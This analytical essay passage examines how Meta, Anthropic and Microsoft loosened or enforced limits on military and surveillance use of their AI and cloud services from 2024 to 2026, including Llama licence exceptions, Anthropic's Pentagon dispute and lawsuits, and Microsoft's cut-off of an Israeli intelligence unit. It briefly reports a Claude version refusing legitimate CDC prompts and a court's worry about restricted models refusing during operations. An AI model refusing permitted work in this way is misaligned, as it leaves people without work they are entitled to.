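Clegg argued that Meta, as an American company, should support the security of the United States and its closest allies. He also expected a worldwide standard for open AI models to emerge whether or not the United States took part, and thought it should be American rather than Chinese. Kaplan added that agencies can download Llama and so run it at any level of classification, or on devices in the field, without sending secrets to an outside provider. The ability to download Llama makes it attractive to armed forces, but also makes the ban hard to enforce.

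These are reasons for letting the US military use Llama, but they do not explain why Meta set no limits on particular uses. A written ban on, say, domestic surveillance would have given government lawyers and contractors a rule to follow, even though Meta could not have checked whether agencies obeyed it. Lawyers and contractors usually take licences seriously.

Meta also had commercial and political reasons. The week before the announcement, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that he wanted Llama to be adopted across the US government. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, linked the change to the argument over whether companies should release models like Llama at all. After the Reuters report, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called for a bill that could in effect have stopped American developers from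 publishing model weights, according to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024). The Deccan Herald carried a report that Meta's executives already feared harsh regulation and that the ChatBIT story had made them more anxious.

The ChatBIT story appeared on a Friday and Clegg's announcement followed on the Monday, but the story probably affected, at most, when and how Meta announced a decision it had already made. Meta can hardly have arranged fourteen partnerships over a weekend, and some of the partners had already built products.

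### One decision or a series of concessions

Meta's list of approved governments looks vulnerable to Volokh's equality slope, in which unequal treatment of similar cases creates pressure for a single rule. Once Britain and Canada had access, France and Germany could ask why two fellow NATO members qualified and they did not. Poland belongs to both NATO and the European Union, but its government is not on the 2025 list, so it could now ask why France and Germany qualify and it does not.

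However, no public record shows any government making this argument to Meta, or Meta accepting it. Israel, which could also claim to be a close US ally, was on neither list, though it is unclear whether it ever applied. Meta has also resisted a similar claim about the same policy's ban on using Llama to operate critical infrastructure such as power grids. Its FAQ says that official certification as an operator does not exempt a company.

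Meta may instead have made a single decision in 2024, to support the United States and its democratic allies, and carried it out in stages. Clegg's post supports this reading, since it already referred to America's "closest allies" and the interests of "the wider democratic world". Kaplan repeated much of its reasoning and some of its wording. Meta's interest in government customers predates the post. In March 2024, Meta told a US government agency that departments and agencies were already building tools on Llama 2, but did not say whether any of them did defence work (Meta, 2024).

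A planning document from 2024 that named France or Japan, or set criteria they met, would strongly support the single-decision explanation. Letters in which governments cited Britain's access, followed by a reversal at Meta, would support the equality slope. It would also help to know whether Meta has refused anyone. In its FAQ, Meta invites government agencies and others with a prohibited use to apply and promises to consider requests case by case, but it does not publish the outcomes. If Meta later added a government that is neither democratic nor a US ally, that would not fit Clegg's reasons and would suggest that the list was growing for some other cause.

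On the evidence so far, a single decision explains the 2025 additions better than the equality slope does. The additions follow from reasons Meta published ten months earlier, whereas the equality slope relies on pressure that nobody has documented.

### Later models and licences

Meta kept the clause in the licences for its later Llama models, even the one it released after the first exception. It has since moved to a new model family, Muse, and at least one Muse licence lacks the clause.

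| Model | Release | How users get it | Military clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Download | Yes |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Download | Yes |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | Download | Yes |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | Only as a closed model | Unclear |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Download | None in the licence |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Download | Unclear |

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids users from removing safety measures, which the Llama 2 policy did not do. In August 2026 Meta still had the Llama 3 policy, with its military clause, on its website.

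*Life After Llama* describes Meta's Muse Spark model as a closed alternative and a break with the company's open approach. Meta could in principle enforce a military-use restriction on a closed model, because requests pass through computers that the company or its partners control.

Meta returned to downloadable models in August with Muse Glimmer, released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use software for any purpose. The only uses that the model's page, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, describes as out of scope are those that break the law, including trade rules, or the licence. The page also refers to a separate usage policy, but it is unclear whether this restricts military work. Unless it does, a Chinese military laboratory that fine-tuned Muse Glimmer would break no rule of Meta's, though it might still break US trade law. Meta called the same conduct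 unauthorised in 2024.

An equality slope would also produce this outcome, one permissive rule for everybody, but Meta seems to have reached it for a different reason. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Meta was trying to win back developers from Chinese open models. In the essay quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Zuckerberg wrote that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI, and asked for lighter rules on training data. A company that wants developers to choose its model has a reason to adopt a licence they already know, and replacing the old licence also removes any military clause it contained.

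It is uncertain whether Meta has made the change permanent. In October it released the much larger Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License. The announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), describes the licence's commercial terms but does not discuss military use. Meta also advertises that the model runs on two desktop computers, so a laboratory could use it without a data centre and without being observed.

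### The five questions

Meta loosened its restriction on military use of Llama in November 2024 and September 2025, and did so again with Muse Glimmer's licence in August 2026. The 2024 change was by far the largest for Llama because it removed Meta's say over how the most powerful customer used it. Meta may also have granted exceptions privately through its case-by-case procedure.

The best-supported mechanism is that the 2024 step reduced the work needed for the 2025 expansion. Twelve of the fourteen partners from 2024 were on Kaplan's 2025 list of companies that would bring Llama to the new allies, counting Accenture and its US federal arm as one. Meta could reuse relationships it had built for the Pentagon, which probably made the expansion easier without being the reason for it.

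The allied governments would probably have gained access even if Meta had begun with the United States alone, since its published reasons covered them from the start. The US exception may have had an outside cause, since Anthropic opened its models to US defence agencies at about the same time and OpenAI had deleted its ban ten months earlier. This suggests that several companies were responding to the same market and the same worry about China. Hegseth's demand that companies allow any lawful use came too late to explain the US exception. Competition from Chinese open models could explain Muse Glimmer's licence even without the earlier exceptions. But those exceptions may have made the clause easier to drop, because it no longer restrained the customers Meta cared most about.

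The Five Eyes partnership could have been a good stopping point because it was an existing group with a clear membership, and Meta had not chosen its members to suit itself. Meta went beyond it within a year. "Key" democratic allies is a much vaguer category, and by promising to consult the US government about adding countries, Meta has given it some influence over which ones are included.

The exceptions look mostly like a revision. Clegg's reasons did not depend on any earlier exception. Someone who wrote the 2023 ban might have accepted them as grounds for helping an allied government, though not for giving up all control over how it used the model. Muse Glimmer's licence is harder to classify because Meta has published no reason for dropping the military clause.

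## Anthropic, 2024–2026

Anthropic spent almost two years loosening its own terms before it refused the Pentagon's in February 2026. Like Meta, it made exceptions for government customers and kept a stricter public usage policy for everyone else. Companies usually keep their talks with the government secret, but Anthropic sued the government over its response to the refusal, and the lawsuits revealed emails and technical details.

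### Exceptions for government customers

In June 2024 Anthropic announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering foreign influence campaigns and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to respond. Its general bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies. That November Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies.

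Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic advertised these models as less likely to refuse work with classified material. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 Anthropic won its two-year Pentagon contract, and in August it agreed with the General Services Administration to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

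By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations (attacks on an adversary's computers). It is unclear when or why Anthropic began to allow those operations. Throughout this period, the policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

| Date | Step | Effect on what the military could do |
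|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Exceptions for selected agencies | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed |
| November 2024 | Partnership with Palantir and Amazon | More customers, but no new uses announced |
| March 2025 | Pentagon begins using Claude Gov | Fewer refusals with classified material |
| July 2025 | Pentagon contract | Wider use, with both prohibitions in place |
| By January 2026 | Looser policy for Pentagon work | Offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection allowed |
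| Autumn 2025 to February 2026 | Talks on a new agreement | Anthropic agrees to drop most remaining restrictions, but the talks fail |

### Limits that existed only on paper

Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy for Pentagon work, which Judge Lin called "a purely contractual limit", or directly see how the military used its model. The commercial version of Claude has safety software that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's software only gave each prompt a risk score and could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

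Anthropic also could not alter a model or shut it down once it was running on a Pentagon system. To change the model's behaviour, the company had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using.

If Claude Gov had complied with a request to profile thousands of Americans from purchased location data, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak or a contractor. Like Meta's ban, the two prohibitions therefore relied mostly on officials and contractors taking the agreement seriously.

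### The talks over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The Pentagon was demanding this privately before Hegseth's January 2026 memo made it general policy.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two prohibitions. Between 4 December and 4 March, Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language about them. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. Anthropic also held that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake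 could be. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

Anthropic may also have been willing to make exceptions to the two prohibitions. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He called this a demand for "an approval role" in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies, and treated the call as a way to relax those policies. Still, a commander who needed a supplier's permission by phone during a fight would have had good reason to object. The offer also means that the prohibitions may have been less absolute than red lines usually are.

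### The ultimatum and the refusal

On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many of the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

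Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

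Michael kept negotiating after Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" and seems to have attached new contract language, but they did not reach an agreement. In April, Amodei had what Anthropic called productive talks at the White House about Mythos, a new model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. The lawsuits do not seem to have been settled after that.

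Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the measures, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown that spring. Lin gave that growth little weight because she had already temporarily blocked the measures.

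### The two designations in court

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The California case concerned Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and a procurement law that Congress passed after a 2010 review of threats to military computer systems. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two courts reached opposite results partly because Congress defined the risk differently in each law.

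| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, insert malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, insert malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
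| Notice to Anthropic | Needed beforehand | Could come afterwards |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Lin held that the law in the California case was aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, whose main worry was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do this. The government stopped defending the claim and argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain hidden flaws, but it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

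Lin also ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to consider it a greater risk. The government answered that Anthropic had spoken about AI safety for years without being punished, and that the government acted only after the company refused the contract term. Lin found that this did not explain why the measures went so far. Her evidence is strongest on Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, because a dispute over military contracts is no reason to stop the housing finance regulator from using Claude.

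In the appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover Anthropic's training of restrictions into Claude. It accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off switch, but reasoned that the company would still shape each new version and that the Pentagon could not use models that "remain trapped in amber".

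The majority also relied on past incidents. Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said the question had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Lin gave the episode much less weight because Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

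The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so it left her judgment on that law in place. The designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems. Lin's judgment also blocks Trump's ban and the order to contractors, so a defence company can use Claude for its non-Pentagon business.

### The dissent and the next supplier

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts such as sabotage, and so covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

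This slippery-slope claim has a clear mechanism, since using the law once makes threats to use it again more credible. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, takes a similar view in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that the ruling could turn a safeguard against espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. OpenAI and Google accepted the Pentagon's terms months before the ruling, so it cannot have influenced them, though Hegseth's designation may have influenced Google. Better evidence would be a supplier giving up a restriction after September 2026 and citing the ruling, but none seems to have done so publicly.

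Lin warned of a different slope, in which the government could punish critics whenever it claimed to have lost trust in them. She had asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not say yes or no. Lin wrote that this exposed "the slippery slope ahead." The lawyer's reluctance is weak evidence about what officials will do, since lawyers avoid concessions that could be used against them in future cases. But the government's argument had no obvious limit, because officials can say they have lost trust in almost any critic.

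On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government appealed Lin's temporary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed her final judgment.

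### The risk of failure during an operation

The Pentagon's main practical argument is that a restricted model could fail soldiers when they need it. The court's majority found the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations "deeply sobering", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). For example, officers planning a strike might rely on Claude to sort reports of enemy positions, and it could decline because a request resembles something it was trained to avoid. The officers would lose time, even if nobody at Anthropic had intervened.

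In 2025 a version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Safeguards can therefore block legitimate government work, but Anthropic built Claude Gov partly to avoid such refusals, and Lin found that government customers had otherwise praised Claude's performance.

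The two prohibitions are separate from the risk of refusals, because a contract clause cannot make a model stop working and removing the clause would not stop a model from refusing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That description also fits other companies' models, including those whose makers accept all lawful uses. The risk of refusals is a reason to test models thoroughly and keep a second supplier available, regardless of the contract's terms.

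The Pentagon's argument is stronger when it concerns dependence, because replacing a model takes months and a supplier that dislikes how planners use its model can decline to provide the next version. The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the Pentagon could address any worry about hidden limits in future models when it decided whether to buy them, Courthouse News reported. The court's majority thought the Pentagon could make a clean break instead of checking every contractor's use of Claude.

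Dependence on Anthropic would justify replacing the company, and even Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. It is a weaker reason to call the company a security risk while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The Pentagon could reply that it needed time to switch and that a known risk was better than losing Claude suddenly. That explains the six months, but it doesn't explain why Michael thought a new contract was "very close" the day after the designation.

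### How long the weapons limit can last

Amodei argued to the Pentagon against autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability, and did not rule them out permanently. In his statement of 26 February, he wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable.

A limit based on what Claude cannot do today may lapse when a better model appears. AI has improved quickly, and Anthropic could decide within a few years that its latest model identifies targets well enough. Anthropic could fairly argue that lifting the limit then would be a revision rather than erosion, because the reason for the limit would be gone. But it does not seem to have published a standard that a model must meet, such as an error rate in realistic tests or a comparison with trained soldiers. Without one,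 executives would judge reliability while a large customer waited, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the model had improved or the standard had weakened.

A published standard would not guarantee that Anthropic kept to it, just as NASA's calculated margin for the O-rings did not stop the shuttle flights. But people could at least see when the standard changed.

The surveillance limit should last longer. Anthropic argues that AI lets a government assemble scattered data about people on a scale the law did not foresee, and more capable models increase that worry. The limit could reasonably lapse if Congress rewrote the law to address the problem. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which is a reason for limiting weapons that does not depend on reliability. Better models would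 not weaken that argument, but Anthropic stressed reliability in its talks with the Pentagon.

### The five questions

Anthropic's policy only became looser from June 2024 until the talks failed, though not every entry in the table loosened it. The Palantir partnership and the 2025 contract brought in more military users without clearly allowing new kinds of work. The clearest changes in permitted use were the 2024 exceptions and the later permission for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic also agreed to give up most of its other restrictions, though this probably never took effect because the two sides signed no new agreement.

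The evidence best supports a cost-lowering slope. By 2025 Anthropic had security clearances, a model for classified work and a partner already inside military networks, so each new use was easier to support. Growth also gave the Pentagon an occasion to reopen the terms. When the two sides discussed a new platform, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. But no known document shows Anthropic using one exception to justify the next. In the same week as the ultimatum, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more dangerous models. That policy is a separate commitment, so the change would be evidence of erosion here only if something linked it to a decision about military use, such as executives using one to justify the other.

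The Pentagon's demand explains most of what Anthropic conceded in the talks, but not the 2024 exceptions, which came more than a year earlier. If Anthropic had refused all military work from the start, it would have had no Pentagon contract to renegotiate and might have kept its other restrictions, but it would have had less influence on what the Pentagon could do with AI. OpenAI signed on the day the talks collapsed, so Anthropic's refusal affected its own military work much more than the military's access to AI.

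Anthropic did stop conceding at the two prohibitions. It had written them into its Pentagon policy before the demand for all lawful uses, had reasons for both, and kept them when refusing meant losing the contract and perhaps billions of dollars. OpenAI and Google faced the same demand and accepted it in some form, so customer pressure alone does not determine where a company stops. The prohibitions were weaker as safeguards because Anthropic could not detect a breach. The surviving weapons limit was also much narrower than the general ban on weapons work Anthropic had kept in 2024.

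The 2024 exceptions look like a revision, because Anthropic's reasons for allowing foreign intelligence analysis did not depend on any earlier exception and might have persuaded the people who wrote the original policy. The change on cyber operations could be revision or erosion, because Anthropic does not seem to have explained it publicly. The concessions in the talks look more like ordinary bargaining, in which Anthropic gave up limits it cared about less to protect two it would not trade. Overall, there is better evidence for bargaining that stopped at those two limits than for gradual erosion. The draft contract Michael sent on 4 March could change that assessment, because it might show whether Anthropic was still holding to both prohibitions or had begun to accept weaker wording.

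## Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit, 2025

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft switched off some of its cloud and AI services for part of Israel's Ministry of Defense. It had found evidence supporting parts of a press report that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was using Microsoft's technology for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft was enforcing terms the customer had already accepted, whereas Anthropic defended its limits by refusing new terms.

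### What the terms forbid

Microsoft says its standard terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but the published terms are less direct. As of February 2025, the acceptable use policy in Microsoft's *For Online Services* forbade customers to use online services illegally or "to violate the rights of others", and did not mention surveillance. The separate code of conduct for AI services does not use the term "mass surveillance" in its April 2025 version, but it bars unlawful surveillance of a person, and ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking that uses someone's personal data without valid consent.

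Suppose an intelligence unit records every phone call in a city. If it uses Microsoft's AI to transcribe the calls and track particular people, it breaks the AI code, because nobody consented. If it only keeps the recordings on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, Microsoft has to argue that storing them breaks a law or violates the callers' rights. The ban on mass surveillance is therefore partly Microsoft's interpretation of broader rules.

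The penalties differ too. Microsoft can, at its sole discretion, cut off a customer who breaks the AI code. Under the acceptable use policy, it promises to suspend a service "only to the extent reasonably necessary" and usually to give notice first.

### The first review

Microsoft employees protested the company's work for the Israeli military. Combs (2025), in *Microsoft Gaza accusations*, reported that several had interrupted a speech by its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, and accused Microsoft of harming civilians in Gaza. Weeks later, on 15 May 2025, Microsoft announced that its staff and an outside firm had investigated the claims by interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents. Microsoft (2025) reported "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud or AI technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the company's terms.

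Microsoft also said that its reviews did not cover software that customers run on their own servers, which it cannot see, or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. The finding was therefore weak evidence about the military's use of computers in general, though it should have been better evidence about its use of Azure, which Microsoft runs itself.

The protests continued that month when an engineer interrupted a speech by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's annual conference. In July, 60 investors holding $80 million of shares asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misuse its AI tools.

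### The stored phone calls

On 6 August *The Guardian* published an investigation with two Israeli-Palestinian outlets. It drew on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked company documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Nadella in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but with Azure it began storing the calls of millions of people in the West Bank and Gaza.

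The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

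Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. One intelligence source doubted that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could have been unaware, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. After publication, the Israeli military said Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own records.

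### The second review and the cut-off

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the new allegations. Later that month, protesters occupied the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

The reviewers examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers privacy. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told staff that the company had found evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, and that it had disabled specified subscriptions. Microsoft did not confirm what the files contained or whether anyone had used them to plan airstrikes.

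### What made enforcement possible

Microsoft had a term it could apply, though the wording was general. On 15 August, before Covington had investigated, Microsoft announced that its standard terms prohibited the kind of use *The Guardian* had described. After that, it would have been hard for the company to confirm the main allegations and leave the services running.

Both reviews relied on Microsoft's own staff and records, but by August reporters had also identified the unit, the kind of data and the country for the reviewers to look at. Smith credited *The Guardian*, whose sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Those commitments do not fully explain why the May review missed the project. Microsoft could have asked its own engineers about it without breaking them, and according to the leaked documents, those engineers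 had worked with the unit daily since early 2022.

Microsoft could cut off the services because they ran in its own data centres. It could also see how much storage a customer used without reading the customer's files. Meta cannot withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded, and Anthropic could not shut down Claude on the Pentagon's systems. Microsoft would have had the same difficulty if the unit had stored the calls on its own servers.

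Microsoft could also afford to lose this customer. In 2023 it estimated that the partnership with the unit would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even $500 million would be $100 million a year, less than 0.05% of Microsoft's annual revenue of well over $200 billion. Israel could not threaten Microsoft's U.S. business the way Hegseth threatened Anthropic's.

Continuing also carried legal risks. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law. Microsoft had never joined Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep the data beyond the reach of foreign regulators.

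### The objection that enforcement was narrow and late

Unit 8200 had used the system for about three years before Microsoft acted, according to *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, by the Quaker campaign group AFSC. GeekWire reported that the company then disabled only some services, while protesters wanted it to cut all ties with the military. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, including some for security and military purposes.

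Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final report on the case, lists those products as software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as language translation, along with work to protect Israel's national networks. The translation service matters because the unit had reportedly used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls. EFF's *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026) credits the company with doing more than its competitors but criticizes it for not saying exactly which services it suspended. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the ministry could still use Microsoft's AI to translate intercepted calls.

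Microsoft can defend the narrow scope of the suspension. Its policy limits a suspension to what is necessary, its evidence concerned particular subscriptions, and withdrawing cyber defence might have harmed civilians whose hospitals and banks depend on secure networks. The delay is harder to defend because Microsoft's engineers had worked so closely with the unit.

The cut-off may also have had little effect on the surveillance. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), *The Guardian* later reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after the August article, and that the unit had planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but another supplier probably enabled the unit to continue.

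### Consequences inside the company

In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well the company checks for human rights risks. In May 2026 the head of its Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, left after an internal investigation, and several managers responsible for governance there reportedly left too. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had examined whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. Microsoft France ran the subsidiary until Nati Amsterdam took over as general manager (Globes, *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager*, 2026).

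Microsoft closed the case in June 2026 with the final report, which does not mention the departures. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, and periodic reviews of whether a project still fits its policies when the work or the political situation changes. The reviews are meant to catch contracts that were acceptable at signing but may become unacceptable as the customer's use grows. Microsoft also said it would look at how it manages security clearances in some countries. An employee with a foreign clearance may know what a customer is doing but be legally unable to tell headquarters. Staff can now report concerns anonymously through an internal portal.

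The ministry reportedly wants to renew its contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mostly for simpler products such as desktop software. It has moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google.

### The Pentagon agreement

On 1 May 2026, while that work was still going on, the Pentagon named Microsoft among eight companies that would put their AI on its classified networks. It described the purpose as "lawful operational use", covering warfighting and intelligence. According to a *New York Times* report in the Miami Herald, the Pentagon said the companies had accepted "any lawful use".

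The agreement seems to conflict with what Microsoft said about Israel. Smith wrote that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and that it had applied this principle "in every country around the world". The principle covers foreigners as well as Americans, while Anthropic's covered only surveillance of Americans. US law protects foreigners abroad much less than it protects Americans, and an American agency that stored the phone calls of a whole foreign population might break no US law. Under an any-lawful-use clause, Microsoft would then have no contractual grounds to object.

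If the Israeli ministry had bought Azure on those terms, Microsoft would have had to dispute the Israeli military's claim that it operates "in accordance with international law". Under its own terms, Microsoft only had to decide that its rules did not permit the use.

| | Israeli ministry, 2025 | Pentagon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Microsoft's standard terms | Any lawful use, according to the Pentagon |
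| Who interprets them | Microsoft | Probably the government's lawyers |
| Where the service runs | Microsoft's commercial data centres | Classified networks |
| Likely cost of cutting service | Part of a contract with one foreign ministry | Loss of federal contracts, and perhaps a designation like Anthropic's |

Two explanations could reconcile the decisions. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of the companies were still finalising details, and Microsoft may have negotiated exceptions that nobody has published. Emil Michael called Microsoft an infrastructure company, and a company that hosts other firms' models may feel less responsible for their use. But the Israeli case was also largely about infrastructure, since the main allegation concerned storage. If the Pentagon has described the terms accurately and Microsoft obtained no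 exception, the two decisions are inconsistent in principle. They make more sense commercially, because in each case Microsoft avoided the more expensive conflict.

### The five questions, in reverse

Microsoft's stated principle did not change while the unit's use of Azure grew, so the case is closer to practical drift than to the rewritten policies of Google and OpenAI. After a meeting in 2021, the unit began storing calls in 2022, and once the war began it wanted to keep more data from Gaza. Microsoft then cut service and tightened its checks, but the later Pentagon agreement apparently loosened its terms for a much larger customer.

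A detailed public account of one prohibited use stopped the drift. Staff protests had already led to a review, which found nothing. The protests probably made the August allegations harder to ignore, and because some of the reporters' sources came from Microsoft, employees may have done more by talking to the press than by interrupting speeches. Exposing a foreign customer's breach of contract was also easier than what Google's staff attempted, which was to stop a contract with their own government.

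Without the investigation, the unit would probably have kept using Azure. Its leaders hoped to increase the stored data tenfold, and Microsoft had just cleared the ministry of breaking its terms. European legal risk might eventually have forced a change, but that risk had existed since at least 2022 without forcing one.

The ban on mass surveillance was a good stopping point once Microsoft had stated it clearly. People can tell the difference between recording suspects and recording a population, and Smith's reason for the limit, that customers need to trust Microsoft with private data, matters to both the company and its customers. But a stopping point works only if someone notices when a customer passes it, and for three years nobody at headquarters seems to have noticed.

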